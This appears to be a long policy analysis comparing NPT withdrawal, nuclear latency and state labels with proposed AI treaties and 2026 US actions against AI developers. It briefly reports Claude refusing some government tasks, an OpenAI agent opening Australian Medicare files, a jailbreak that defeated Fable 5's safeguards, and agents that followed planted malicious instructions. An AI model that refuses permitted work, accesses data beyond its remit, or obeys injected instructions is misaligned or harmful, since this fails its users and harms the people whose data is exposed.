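North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), inspectors soon found that its nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared, which suggested that it had more. North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that seemed to store waste. When the agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. It suspended the notice in June after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

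For the next nine years, North Korea claimed a "unique" status under the treaty and allowed only limited inspection. In 1994 it removed the fuel from its main reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and related plants at Yongbyon in return for two civilian power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

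The agreement collapsed after American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The oil deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*.

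North Korea also said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, as PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reported. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that had been under IAEA seal. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006 and has tested five more since.

North Korea gained less from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty than one might expect. In 1979, six years before it joined, it began building the reactor that later made its plutonium, without foreign help. Its main gains from membership were time and, after 1994, oil. The other members also gained, because inspectors kept the reactor's fuel rods out of use for eight years.

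### Did North Korea leave?

Governments have never settled whether or when North Korea left the treaty. North Korea says it left on 11 January 2003. If it had to give fresh notice, it left on 10 April, three months after the announcement. Some governments do not recognise the withdrawal.

North Korea's argument is the weakest. If the days served before a suspension still counted, any member could serve 89 days, suspend its notice, and keep the right to leave on one day's notice indefinitely. The Security Council would have no time to respond, which would defeat the purpose of the notice. The April date is more plausible. Kirgis notes that the short notice does not necessarily invalidate the withdrawal, because Article X words the notice as a promise, not a condition of leaving.

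The Security Council could have clarified in April 2003 whether North Korea had left the NPT, but it did not issue a statement. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, have not issued one either, and chairs of NPT meetings have kept North Korea's nameplate themselves to avoid a decision. The treaty has 190 or 191 members, depending on whether North Korea is counted. In May 2026, during a review conference of the treaty's members, North Korea's UN ambassador said his country "is not bound by the NPT in any case", according to *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation* (Gokmen, 2026).

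The answer determines how to classify the six tests. If North Korea is still a member, each test broke the treaty, but if it left, its position since then has been similar to India's. The dispute has mattered little in practice because the Security Council's sanctions bind North Korea either way. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, the end of a treaty normally leaves existing legal responsibilities in place, so North Korea can be both a state that withdrew and one that broke the rules before it did.

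### Iran's possible withdrawal

Iran could become the second country to leave the NPT. In March 2026 a lawmaker announced a fast-tracked withdrawal bill, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that the bill's supporters cited Article X and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, but said that Iran still did not seek nuclear weapons. On 23 November the head of the parliament's national security committee said that parliament could urgently pass such a law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Vesti's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Passing a law would not by itself give notice under Article X, and Iran does not appear to have given any.

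Iran would have a better case under Article X than North Korea had, since the bombing of its nuclear sites is clearly related to the subject of the treaty. But its withdrawal would probably do more immediate damage, because inspectors would lose their legal right to look for the enriched uranium they have been unable to verify since June 2025. The finding of Iran's non-compliance would remain.

### Leaving the MIRI treaty

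The MIRI draft would make leaving much harder. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the treaty's officials confirm that it could no longer train or run dangerous AI. It would also have to hand over or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit. After it left, members could still act against it under Article XII, as they could against any non-party.

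Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they found in past treaties. They cite North Korea as a reason for the conditions, because the penalties it faced after leaving did not stop its weapons programme.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre, members might want to leave so they could stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members waiting while the outsider trained its model. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

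| Agreement | Notice | What a departing member must give up | Consequences after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Nothing | Possible action by the Security Council |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Nothing specified | Not specified |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Possible action by any member, including force |

A long notice period does little good if the departing country keeps its chips, so surrendering the chips matters more than the length of the notice. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Even after giving a full year's notice, the country could have a new frontier model about a month after leaving.

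But a country that wanted to race ahead would have little reason to surrender its chips. North Korea expelled its inspectors two weeks before it announced its withdrawal, and an AI power could also expel inspectors before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues suggest technical solutions, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would not depend on the departing country's cooperation. But they would also let a government shut down another country's computers in an unrelated dispute, and hackers might learn to use them.

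The clause is also harsh on a country that leaves for a harmless reason, such as the cost of inspections or a leak of its companies' secrets. Such a country would lose even the clusters that run its hospitals' software. A better clause would let a departing country keep its chips as long as inspectors could still monitor them.

No version of the clause can make a country give up everything it gained as a member. Its researchers would remember what they had learned, and it could hide a copy of a model's weights before the inspectors arrived.

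### Anthropic's changed pledge

Companies can also abandon commitments. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safety measures. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

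Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do useful safety research. It also said that a company acting alone would struggle to achieve some of the protections Anthropic had planned for more capable models. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

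These reasons resemble those Finke expects a country to give for leaving an AI treaty, since both involve a rival that did not accept the same limits. They are reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters most when a company has much to lose by pausing, so outsiders should now give less weight to similar promises from any company.

Even so, changing the policy was quite different from leaving the NPT. Anthropic had made its pledge alone and could revise it, whereas NPT members made their promises in exchange for promises from others. Anthropic also remained subject to laws such as California's SB 53. Replacing the old policy would have broken it only if Anthropic had already reached the point at which it had promised to pause.

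The comparison is closer for the commitments that Anthropic and 15 other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Reserving the right to continue because competitors are close behind seems incompatible with that promise. But each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it still complies.

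SB 53 also contains a weak equivalent of the NPT's Article X. A large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore explain the change after making it, whereas NPT members must give their reasons three months before they leave. Requiring notice before a company weakened a safety commitment would be a small burden on the company and would give customers, employees and regulators time to object.

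### Latency and hedging

Scholars of nuclear weapons distinguish a state's ability to build a bomb, called *nuclear latency*, from a policy of keeping that option open, called *nuclear hedging*. They often measure latency by how quickly the state could build a weapon with the technology it already has. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) defines hedging as maintaining, or appearing to maintain, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity.

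A country can have latency without hedging. The Netherlands, for example, has a large uranium enrichment plant, but few people think it wants to keep the option of building a bomb. A threshold state has so much latency that it could build a weapon soon after deciding to.

A state can reach this point without breaking the NPT, because the treaty allows enrichment and plutonium separation for peaceful purposes. Asterisk describes how a compliant state could come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon. By the time uranium is enriched to 60%, most of the work needed to turn it into bomb material is done. Producing one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from 60% enriched uranium, it takes only two or three.

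### Japan and Iran

Japan and Iran show why technical ability is a poor guide to how other governments treat a country.

| | Japan | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Possible bomb material | More than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, and more in Britain and France | About 441 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% before the June 2025 attacks |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol in force since 1999 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021; normal inspections stopped in June 2025 |
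| Public position | A 1967 pledge not to possess, make or admit nuclear weapons | Says it does not seek nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear-armed ally committed to its defence | The United States | None |

By the IAEA's measure, Japan's domestic plutonium would be enough for more than 1,000 bombs, compared with about ten for Iran's uranium. Japan's plutonium comes from power reactors and is less convenient for weapons. Iran had studied weapon design, though the 2025 attacks damaged its plants. Despite these differences, both countries could have obtained material for a first bomb fairly quickly, but only Iran has faced sanctions and air strikes over its programme.

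The difference is partly due to inspection. The IAEA has regularly concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but in 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Alliances matter too, because Japan can rely on American protection, and American officials would probably notice if Japan started preparing to leave the NPT.

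It is reasonable to worry less about a country whose nuclear material inspectors can count. If Japan began moving plutonium out of its declared stores, other countries would probably find out within weeks. Critics see this treatment as favouritism towards an American ally, with some evidence: Japanese governments have said since the 1950s that their constitution does not forbid a small defensive nuclear arsenal. Inspectors also cannot tell what a future Japanese government will want, and Japan could withdraw under Article X with the same three months' notice as any other country.

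### What a threshold AI developer would be

A threshold AI developer could be defined as a company that has the chips, staff and methods to train a dangerous model but has not trained one. This is the closest equivalent of nuclear latency. This definition covers many companies, including most frontier laboratories and perhaps some large cloud providers. If the MIRI treaty took effect, nearly every former frontier laboratory would become a threshold developer on the same day, because it would still have its staff and, at first, its chips.

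A company might also own a model with a dangerous capability that nobody has yet elicited. Eliciting a capability means getting a model to use it, for example with better prompts, software tools or some fine-tuning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Google model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from about 18% to 57%, with no further training, when the prompt included examples with the reasoning written out. For this reason, the MIRI draft would have officials track new prompting methods.

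Unlike a country with a nuclear bomb, a developer could easily have a dangerous model without knowing it. Such a developer would not have decided to hedge, so a regulator could learn very little from its intentions. Once anyone has elicited the capability, though, the developer plainly has a dangerous model and is no longer on the threshold.

A regulator can monitor training at a company that has chips but no dangerous model. If a company already has such a model, the regulator should secure the weights and retest the model whenever methods improve. Treating that company as merely "able to build" would be a mistake, because a thief could copy its model today and learn how to use it later.

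### How long the gap is

The time between being able to build and having built may be shorter for AI than for nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how long an actor would need to build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. The table gives rough estimates.

| Starting point | Remaining work | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| A model with an unelicited capability | Better prompts, tools or fine-tuning | Days to months |
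| 100,000 H100s, staff and methods | A 10^26 FLOP training run | 1 month, plus preparation and testing |
| Staff, methods and chips, but no data centre | Construction and the same run | 5 to 13 months, plus preparation and testing |
| Iran before June 2025 | More enrichment, then making a weapon | 1 or 2 weeks for the first bomb's material, then months or more |
| North Korea after it expelled inspectors | Separating plutonium, then making and testing a weapon | Nearly 4 years |

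The gap may be short because a data centre needs no visible conversion before it starts training a model. A developer also needs to succeed only once, because it can copy the finished model as often as it likes, whereas a state with one bomb still has to make the material for the next. A developer can even cross the threshold by accident if it discovers a better way to use a model it already has.

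The comparison is partly uneven, however, because the AI figures end when a model exists, while the longer nuclear figures end with a working weapon. Iran's time to produce enough material, one or two weeks, was shorter than the month-long training run. A fairer AI figure would include the time needed to turn a model into an attack. That may be short for a cyberattack, but someone making a biological weapon would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

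Evidence also suggests that chips and money do not quickly produce a frontier model. xAI was founded in 2023 with plenty of money and experienced researchers, but took until early 2025 to release a model close to the frontier. Finke uses an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, even though Chinese developers already have skilled staff and many chips. Delays like these would count against the claim that the gap is only weeks, at least for a developer that has never trained a frontier model. They are weaker evidence about a laboratory that has already trained several and has only agreed to stop.

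Researchers could test the elicitation part of the claim by applying today's best prompts and tools to open-weight models from two or three years ago. If the old models gained little in dangerous areas, regulators could put more trust in tests that find no dangerous capability. Large gains would suggest that some models now in use will turn out to be dangerous later.

The length of the gap determines how often inspectors need to look. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn either into a bomb. For natural and low-enriched uranium, which need much more work, its goal is a year. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so even daily visits could miss it. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or records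 of past work that the operator could not alter.

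## Rogue states, foreign adversaries and security risks as labels

Governments worry less about Japan's plutonium than about Iran's uranium partly because Japan is an American ally. They often turn judgements like this into official identity labels, which classify a country or company by its nationality, alliances or presumed intentions. A finding of capability, by contrast, requires evidence about the technology, and a finding of breach requires proof that someone had a duty and failed to meet it. An identity label may still be accurate, and officials may have secret evidence for it.

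Labels based on a developer's identity are harder to lose than findings that it broke a rule, because a developer labelled for its nationality may have nothing to correct, while one that missed a report can still file it.

### From "backlash states" to "outliers"

In *Confronting Backlash States* (1994), Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, called Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea "backlash states" and "rogue regimes", an early version of the American vocabulary for such countries. He saw them as resisting a worldwide move towards democracy and free markets. The labels supported a policy of containing these countries and eventually transforming them. In the Persian Gulf, that meant containing Iran and Iraq at the same time, after earlier attempts to build up one against the other had gone badly.

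Lake's five countries had very different records under the NPT. By 1994 the IAEA's board had found Iraq and North Korea in non-compliance. Iran and Libya were members with no such finding against them, and Cuba did not join until 2002. Iran and Libya both later turned out to have hidden nuclear work from inspectors, so Lake's suspicion of them was more accurate than the official record. His suspicion was misplaced for Cuba, which had no weapons programme.

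"Rogue state" became the usual term later in the decade. By 2000 it covered seven countries, the original five plus Sudan and Syria. The same seven were on the State Department's list of terrorism sponsors. According to the Japan Times' *Suddenly no more rogues* (2000), Washington had seen these countries as having hostile intent towards the United States. Critics such as the political scientist Robert Litwak complained that officials applied the term selectively, often leaving out Syria, which they needed for Middle East peace talks, and keeping Cuba in largely because of domestic politics.

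On 19 June 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced that the United States would replace the term "rogue states" with "states of concern". She listed their support for terrorism, their missiles and "their desire to disrupt the international system" as the concerns, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that the old category "has outlived its usefulness" but that policy had not really changed (Mufson, 2000, *U.S. Drops Term 'Rogue State'*).

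The new term was meant to give diplomats more flexibility. Boucher said a single description no longer fitted every country, according to Mail & Guardian's *USA drops "rogue state" classification* (2000). Simeone (2000) noted that the United States lifted some sanctions on North Korea the same day, which would have been harder to explain if North Korea were still officially a rogue state. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, called the change "welcome and overdue" but asked how much American missile defence plans had driven it.

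The milder term "states of concern" was no better at distinguishing countries that had improved from those that had not. American Foreign Relations' *Post cold War Policy Rogue states and states of concern* reports that a reporter asked Boucher whether some countries had progressed to "states of concern" while others remained rogues, and he confirmed that all of them were now states of concern.

President George W. Bush's administration soon brought "rogue states" back. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002 listed traits these states shared, including brutality towards their own people, violations of treaties, pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and hatred of the United States. Inspectors can look for treaty violations and weapons programmes but not for hatred, and combining all of these in one definition made it difficult to say which of them a country would have to change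 to lose the label. The strategy used the term to argue for acting against such states before they could attack.

President Obama preferred the term "outliers". His Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010 promised not to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the NPT that was meeting its non-proliferation obligations. When he explained the policy to the *New York Times*, he called Iran and North Korea outliers to which the promise would not apply. The exclusion was meant to give them a reason to comply, since they could earn the promise by following the treaty's rules.

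Of all these terms, "outlier" came closest to a finding of breach, but Obama's examples were selective. He did not name India, Israel or Pakistan, which also fell outside the promise because they were not parties to the treaty.

### Foreign adversaries and the Entity List

American technology law now relies more on the term "foreign adversary". Commerce Department rules published in 2021 define it as a foreign government or person with a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to American national security. The rules named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. A separate defence procurement law has a shorter list of "covered nations" that leaves out Cuba and Venezuela. Neither list depends on ability in AI, and the first includes Cuba even though it has no frontier developer.

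The US Commerce Department's Entity List, kept since 1997, names companies and organisations. Officials can add one if they have reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on additions by majority vote. Removals require a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list.

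Once a company is on the list, anyone who wants to send it goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials often refuse by default. The list does not prohibit Americans from buying the company's products or using its models, and it does not require the company to submit reports or accept inspections.

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025. The department said that they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The public notice included no test results for Zhipu's models or figure for its training compute. The stated reason concerned whom the research helped, not whether the models were dangerous or whether Zhipu had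 concealed them.

The claim may well be true, since Chinese policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. A government would be unwise to publish its intelligence on a particular company, but without it, a reader of the notice cannot judge how strong the evidence is, or whether Zhipu did more for the Chinese military than American developers do for their own. Zhipu was still on the list when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

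### Listing models by origin

The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would classify AI products by country of origin. Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced it in both chambers in June 2025. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials who advise on risks in government purchasing, would list AI developed by companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Federal agencies could not buy or use anything on the list, with exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

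A developer could get its product off the list by showing that no adversary country controlled or influenced it, but not by passing safety tests or inviting inspectors. The list would therefore keep a harmless Chinese translation tool but never include a French model that could attack power grids. This would be a poor way to decide which developers are dangerous, but it is defensible for a purchasing rule, because an agency may reasonably refuse software from a company that a hostile government can give orders to.

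The restrictions on DeepSeek have more varied grounds. After the company became famous in January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked its app because DeepSeek had not adequately explained how it handled personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads in February for similar reasons and allowed them again in April, after the company made changes. Both decisions were based on DeepSeek's conduct, and the South Korean case shows that the company could correct the problem.

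Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems on security grounds. Texas, New York and several US federal agencies did the same. Congress then required the Pentagon, through the defence authorisation act for 2026, to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer. None of these American measures stops private citizens from using the app.

Most of the security concern is about DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to servers in China. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and American cloud companies have offered the models on their own servers, so no data has to leave the country. A ban on the weights therefore needs a different justification, such as a hidden flaw or unusually weak protection against misuse.

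There is some evidence of weak protection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This is a better reason for caution than the company's nationality, because the same result would count equally against an American model. The centre is part of a government that is competing with China, though, so it would help if testers elsewhere repeated the work.

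### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the American government also used security powers against a domestic developer. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in early March he did so under two laws.

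The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not meet this definition. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Congress aimed the law at covert acts such as malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms.

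The government's evidence of hostility was weak. A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, warned of backdoors through which the company could disable Claude during military operations. The government later retreated from this claim, and it did not contradict Anthropic's showing that the company could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left officials' distrust of Anthropic, which they attributed largely to the company's statements in the press.

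Officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage either. Three days before the designation was announced, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael wrote to its chief executive that they were "very close here" on a contract. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and failed to follow the law's procedures, but she did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

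Hegseth's public announcement had gone further than either law. He declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for this order.

The Pentagon won the case about the second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Its definition covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt its use, whether or not that person is an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed.

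The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, under the ruling, a designation does not require hostile or malicious intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage. She thought the majority's reading would leave contractors choosing between meeting the defence secretary's demands and being designated a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

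The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable. A commander needs to know whether a system will work, and the court cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. But an army that doubts a product can choose not to buy it. The designation also keeps Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon and gives Anthropic a label that many people associate with spies and saboteurs.

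The two courts were interpreting different laws, so their rulings do not strictly contradict each other. The second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

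Neither designation included an accusation that Anthropic had concealed a capability or broken a reporting rule. The company had let the Pentagon test each model before using it, and had gone through 18 months of vetting in 2024 and 2025 to receive a top-secret facility clearance. It would therefore be almost completely wrong to take "supply chain risk" to mean that the company operated outside inspection.

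### The June export order

In the government's second measure against Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties in his letter, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He also cited laws there on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed the restriction.

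Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra protections that blocked some cybersecurity tasks. Someone who defeated those protections might therefore get abilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for a small group of approved users. The company called the jailbreak narrow and the order disproportionate.

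The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. The company shut both models down for every customer instead of sorting them by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

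The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the shutdown, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

This order was based more on capability than the Pentagon's designations were, since it named two models and did not cover Anthropic's weaker ones. It applied the identity label to users, based on their nationality. A British hospital's security engineer needed a licence, as did a Chinese intelligence officer, but an American criminal did not. Nationality is a crude predictor of misuse, but a government that has just learned of a serious jailbreak may not have time to design a better test.

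A short emergency order is easier to defend than a permanent label, but the government's failure to state a reason is harder to defend. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. If the government had told other developers what the weakness was, even confidentially, they could have checked their own models for it.

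The table compares what officials had to claim under each measure.

| Measure | Official claim | Did it depend on what a model could do? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Zhipu) | The company's activities harm American security or foreign policy interests | Only indirectly | Unanimous committee vote |
| No Adversarial AI Act (proposed) | The developer comes from an adversary country | No | Proof that no adversary country controls or influences it |
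| § 3252 designation (Anthropic) | An adversary may sabotage a national security system | No | Lin's ruling set it aside |
| § 4713 designation (Anthropic) | The supplier may disrupt a product's use | Partly, because Claude had refused some tasks | A rehearing, or a change of mind at the Pentagon |
| June export order (Anthropic) | Foreign access requires a licence | Probably, though the letter did not explain | Review by the Commerce Department |

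### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two developers have trained identical models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks. Neither has reported its model to an outside body or admitted an inspector, and their security is equally good. One is in a country allied with the United States and the other is in a rival country. Any test based on capability or reporting would classify them identically, but an American adversary list would include only the developer in the rival country.

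The best argument for treating rivals' and allies' developers differently is that a rival government is much more likely than an ally to order its developer to use the model against American targets. The table gives hypothetical chances that each developer's model seriously harms the United States within a year, assuming the damage is the same in each case. The totals are approximate because they ignore the small chance of two such events in one year.

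| Cause of harm | Allied developer | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's government uses the model to attack | 1% | 10% |
| The model causes harm by accident | 5% | 5% |
| A thief copies the model and uses it | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 11% | 20% |

On these numbers, the rival's developer deserves more attention, but it is only about twice as dangerous as the other developer, even though its government is ten times as likely to attack. A policy that dealt only with the rival would miss about 35% of the combined risk. If the chances of an accident and of theft were each 0.5%, the total risk would be 2% for the other developer and 11% for the rival's, and the policy would miss only about 15%. An identity label is therefore a better guide to danger when more of the danger comes from deliberate attacks by governments.

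The incidents of 2026 suggest that accidents deserve considerable weight. OpenAI's agent opened Australian Medicare files even though the United States and Australia are close allies, and nobody has suggested that the American government ordered it to. But these cases did far less damage than a state's cyberattack could, so they do not show that accidents are the larger danger.

A second argument is that an ally's developer may be easier to hold accountable. An ally may have independent courts, a free press and a government that responds to requests from Washington. If its developer caused harm, American victims could sue and officials could ask for the company's records. A rival government might deny the harm and protect its developer.

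But the assumption of equal secrecy weakens the argument about accountability more than the one about intent. A court cannot order a company to fix a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Friendly relations also don't guarantee access; Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's testers. An ally's courts and regulators would reduce the danger only if someone used them to end the secrecy.

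Critics of selective labels object that they make a regime meant to prevent dangerous AI look as if it is about power. A country outside both alliances will notice that the same model leads to sanctions against a developer in a rival state but not against one in an allied state. It may then doubt the regime's technical findings, including the correct ones. Both developers also have little reason to admit inspectors if the rival's would keep its label anyway and the ally's would not be punished for refusing.

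China has its own "unreliable entity list", on which it has put American defence companies, and from Beijing's point of view OpenAI is the developer in the rival country. Each government can defend its list as a matter of national security. An international agency with both countries as members could not adopt either list, because its inspectors would need a definition of danger that did not depend on taking either country's side.

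Hostile intent gives a government good reason to refuse advanced chips to a rival while selling them to an ally, whether or not the refusal works in the long run. Supporters of different treatment can also argue that no government will ignore hostile intent, and that a regime would be less credible if it pretended otherwise. But neither point justifies exempting the ally from the duty to report, because both developers in the example have a model that could cause great harm and a government that may not know about it.

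A regime could apply the same capability tests and reporting duties to a developer in a country that rivals the United States and to one in an allied country, and let each member government decide separately which developers it trusts. It might publish a record of what each developer's model can do, which duties the developer has met, and which governments have labelled it and why. If the developer in the rival country then opened its data centres to inspectors and the one in the allied country still refused, the record would show that the first had become easier to check. The United States might reasonably keep its chip restrictions on the first developer, but it should worry more than before about the second.

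## Inducements, denial of supplies, sanctions and force

Once a government has classified a developer, it can reward the developer's country for joining a regime, put the country on a public list, refuse to sell it chips, cut off its other trade or, at the extreme, destroy its data centres. The right choice depends partly on the developer's standing. A country that never joined the regime has broken no promise, so punishing it is hard to justify, but members are free to stop selling to it.

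| Response | Mainly meant for | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements | Countries that never joined, and members that might leave | Libya, although it was a member in breach |
| Public listing | Any country with weak rules, member or not | The Financial Action Task Force's lists |
| Denial of supplies | Countries that never joined | The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule |
| Sanctions | Members in breach, and countries that have withdrawn | North Korea since 2006 |
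| Force | Anyone believed to be close to a catastrophic capability | Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor |
| Incident channels | Rivals that share no inspection regime | The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 |

None of these suits a company that lawfully keeps quiet about an in-house model. The remedy in that case is a duty to report.

### Inducements

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes a treaty that would let member countries use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial AI. Richer members would also give poorer ones technical help and help cover their costs. The team expects the United States and China to join early and do much of the monitoring while it is most expensive, which would make it cheaper for small countries to join later.

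Membership fees would probably not deter many countries. MIRI's draft bases contributions on the United Nations scale, under which the poorest members pay 0.001% of the budget. If the treaty's agency spent a hypothetical $500 million a year, such a country would owe $5,000. Complying at home would cost far more, because each member has to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit within 120 days, move it to a declared site and set up an agency to police AI research. Cost-sharing would help most if it paid for this domestic work.

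Shared computing is a good offer mainly for countries with few chips. A country that has spent billions of dollars on its own data centres would be giving up control of them in exchange for access to someone else's. Members would also receive each other's models only with the owner's consent. To attract countries with many chips, the team would rely on those countries' dependence on trade and technological exchange with the United States, China or both, and on access to American and Chinese AI technology.

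Some of the inducements are for individuals. The coalition would fund safer research jobs for former frontier model developers, which would make them more expensive for an outside country to hire. The draft's notes cite the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research after the Cold War. This seems promising because few people know how to train a frontier model.

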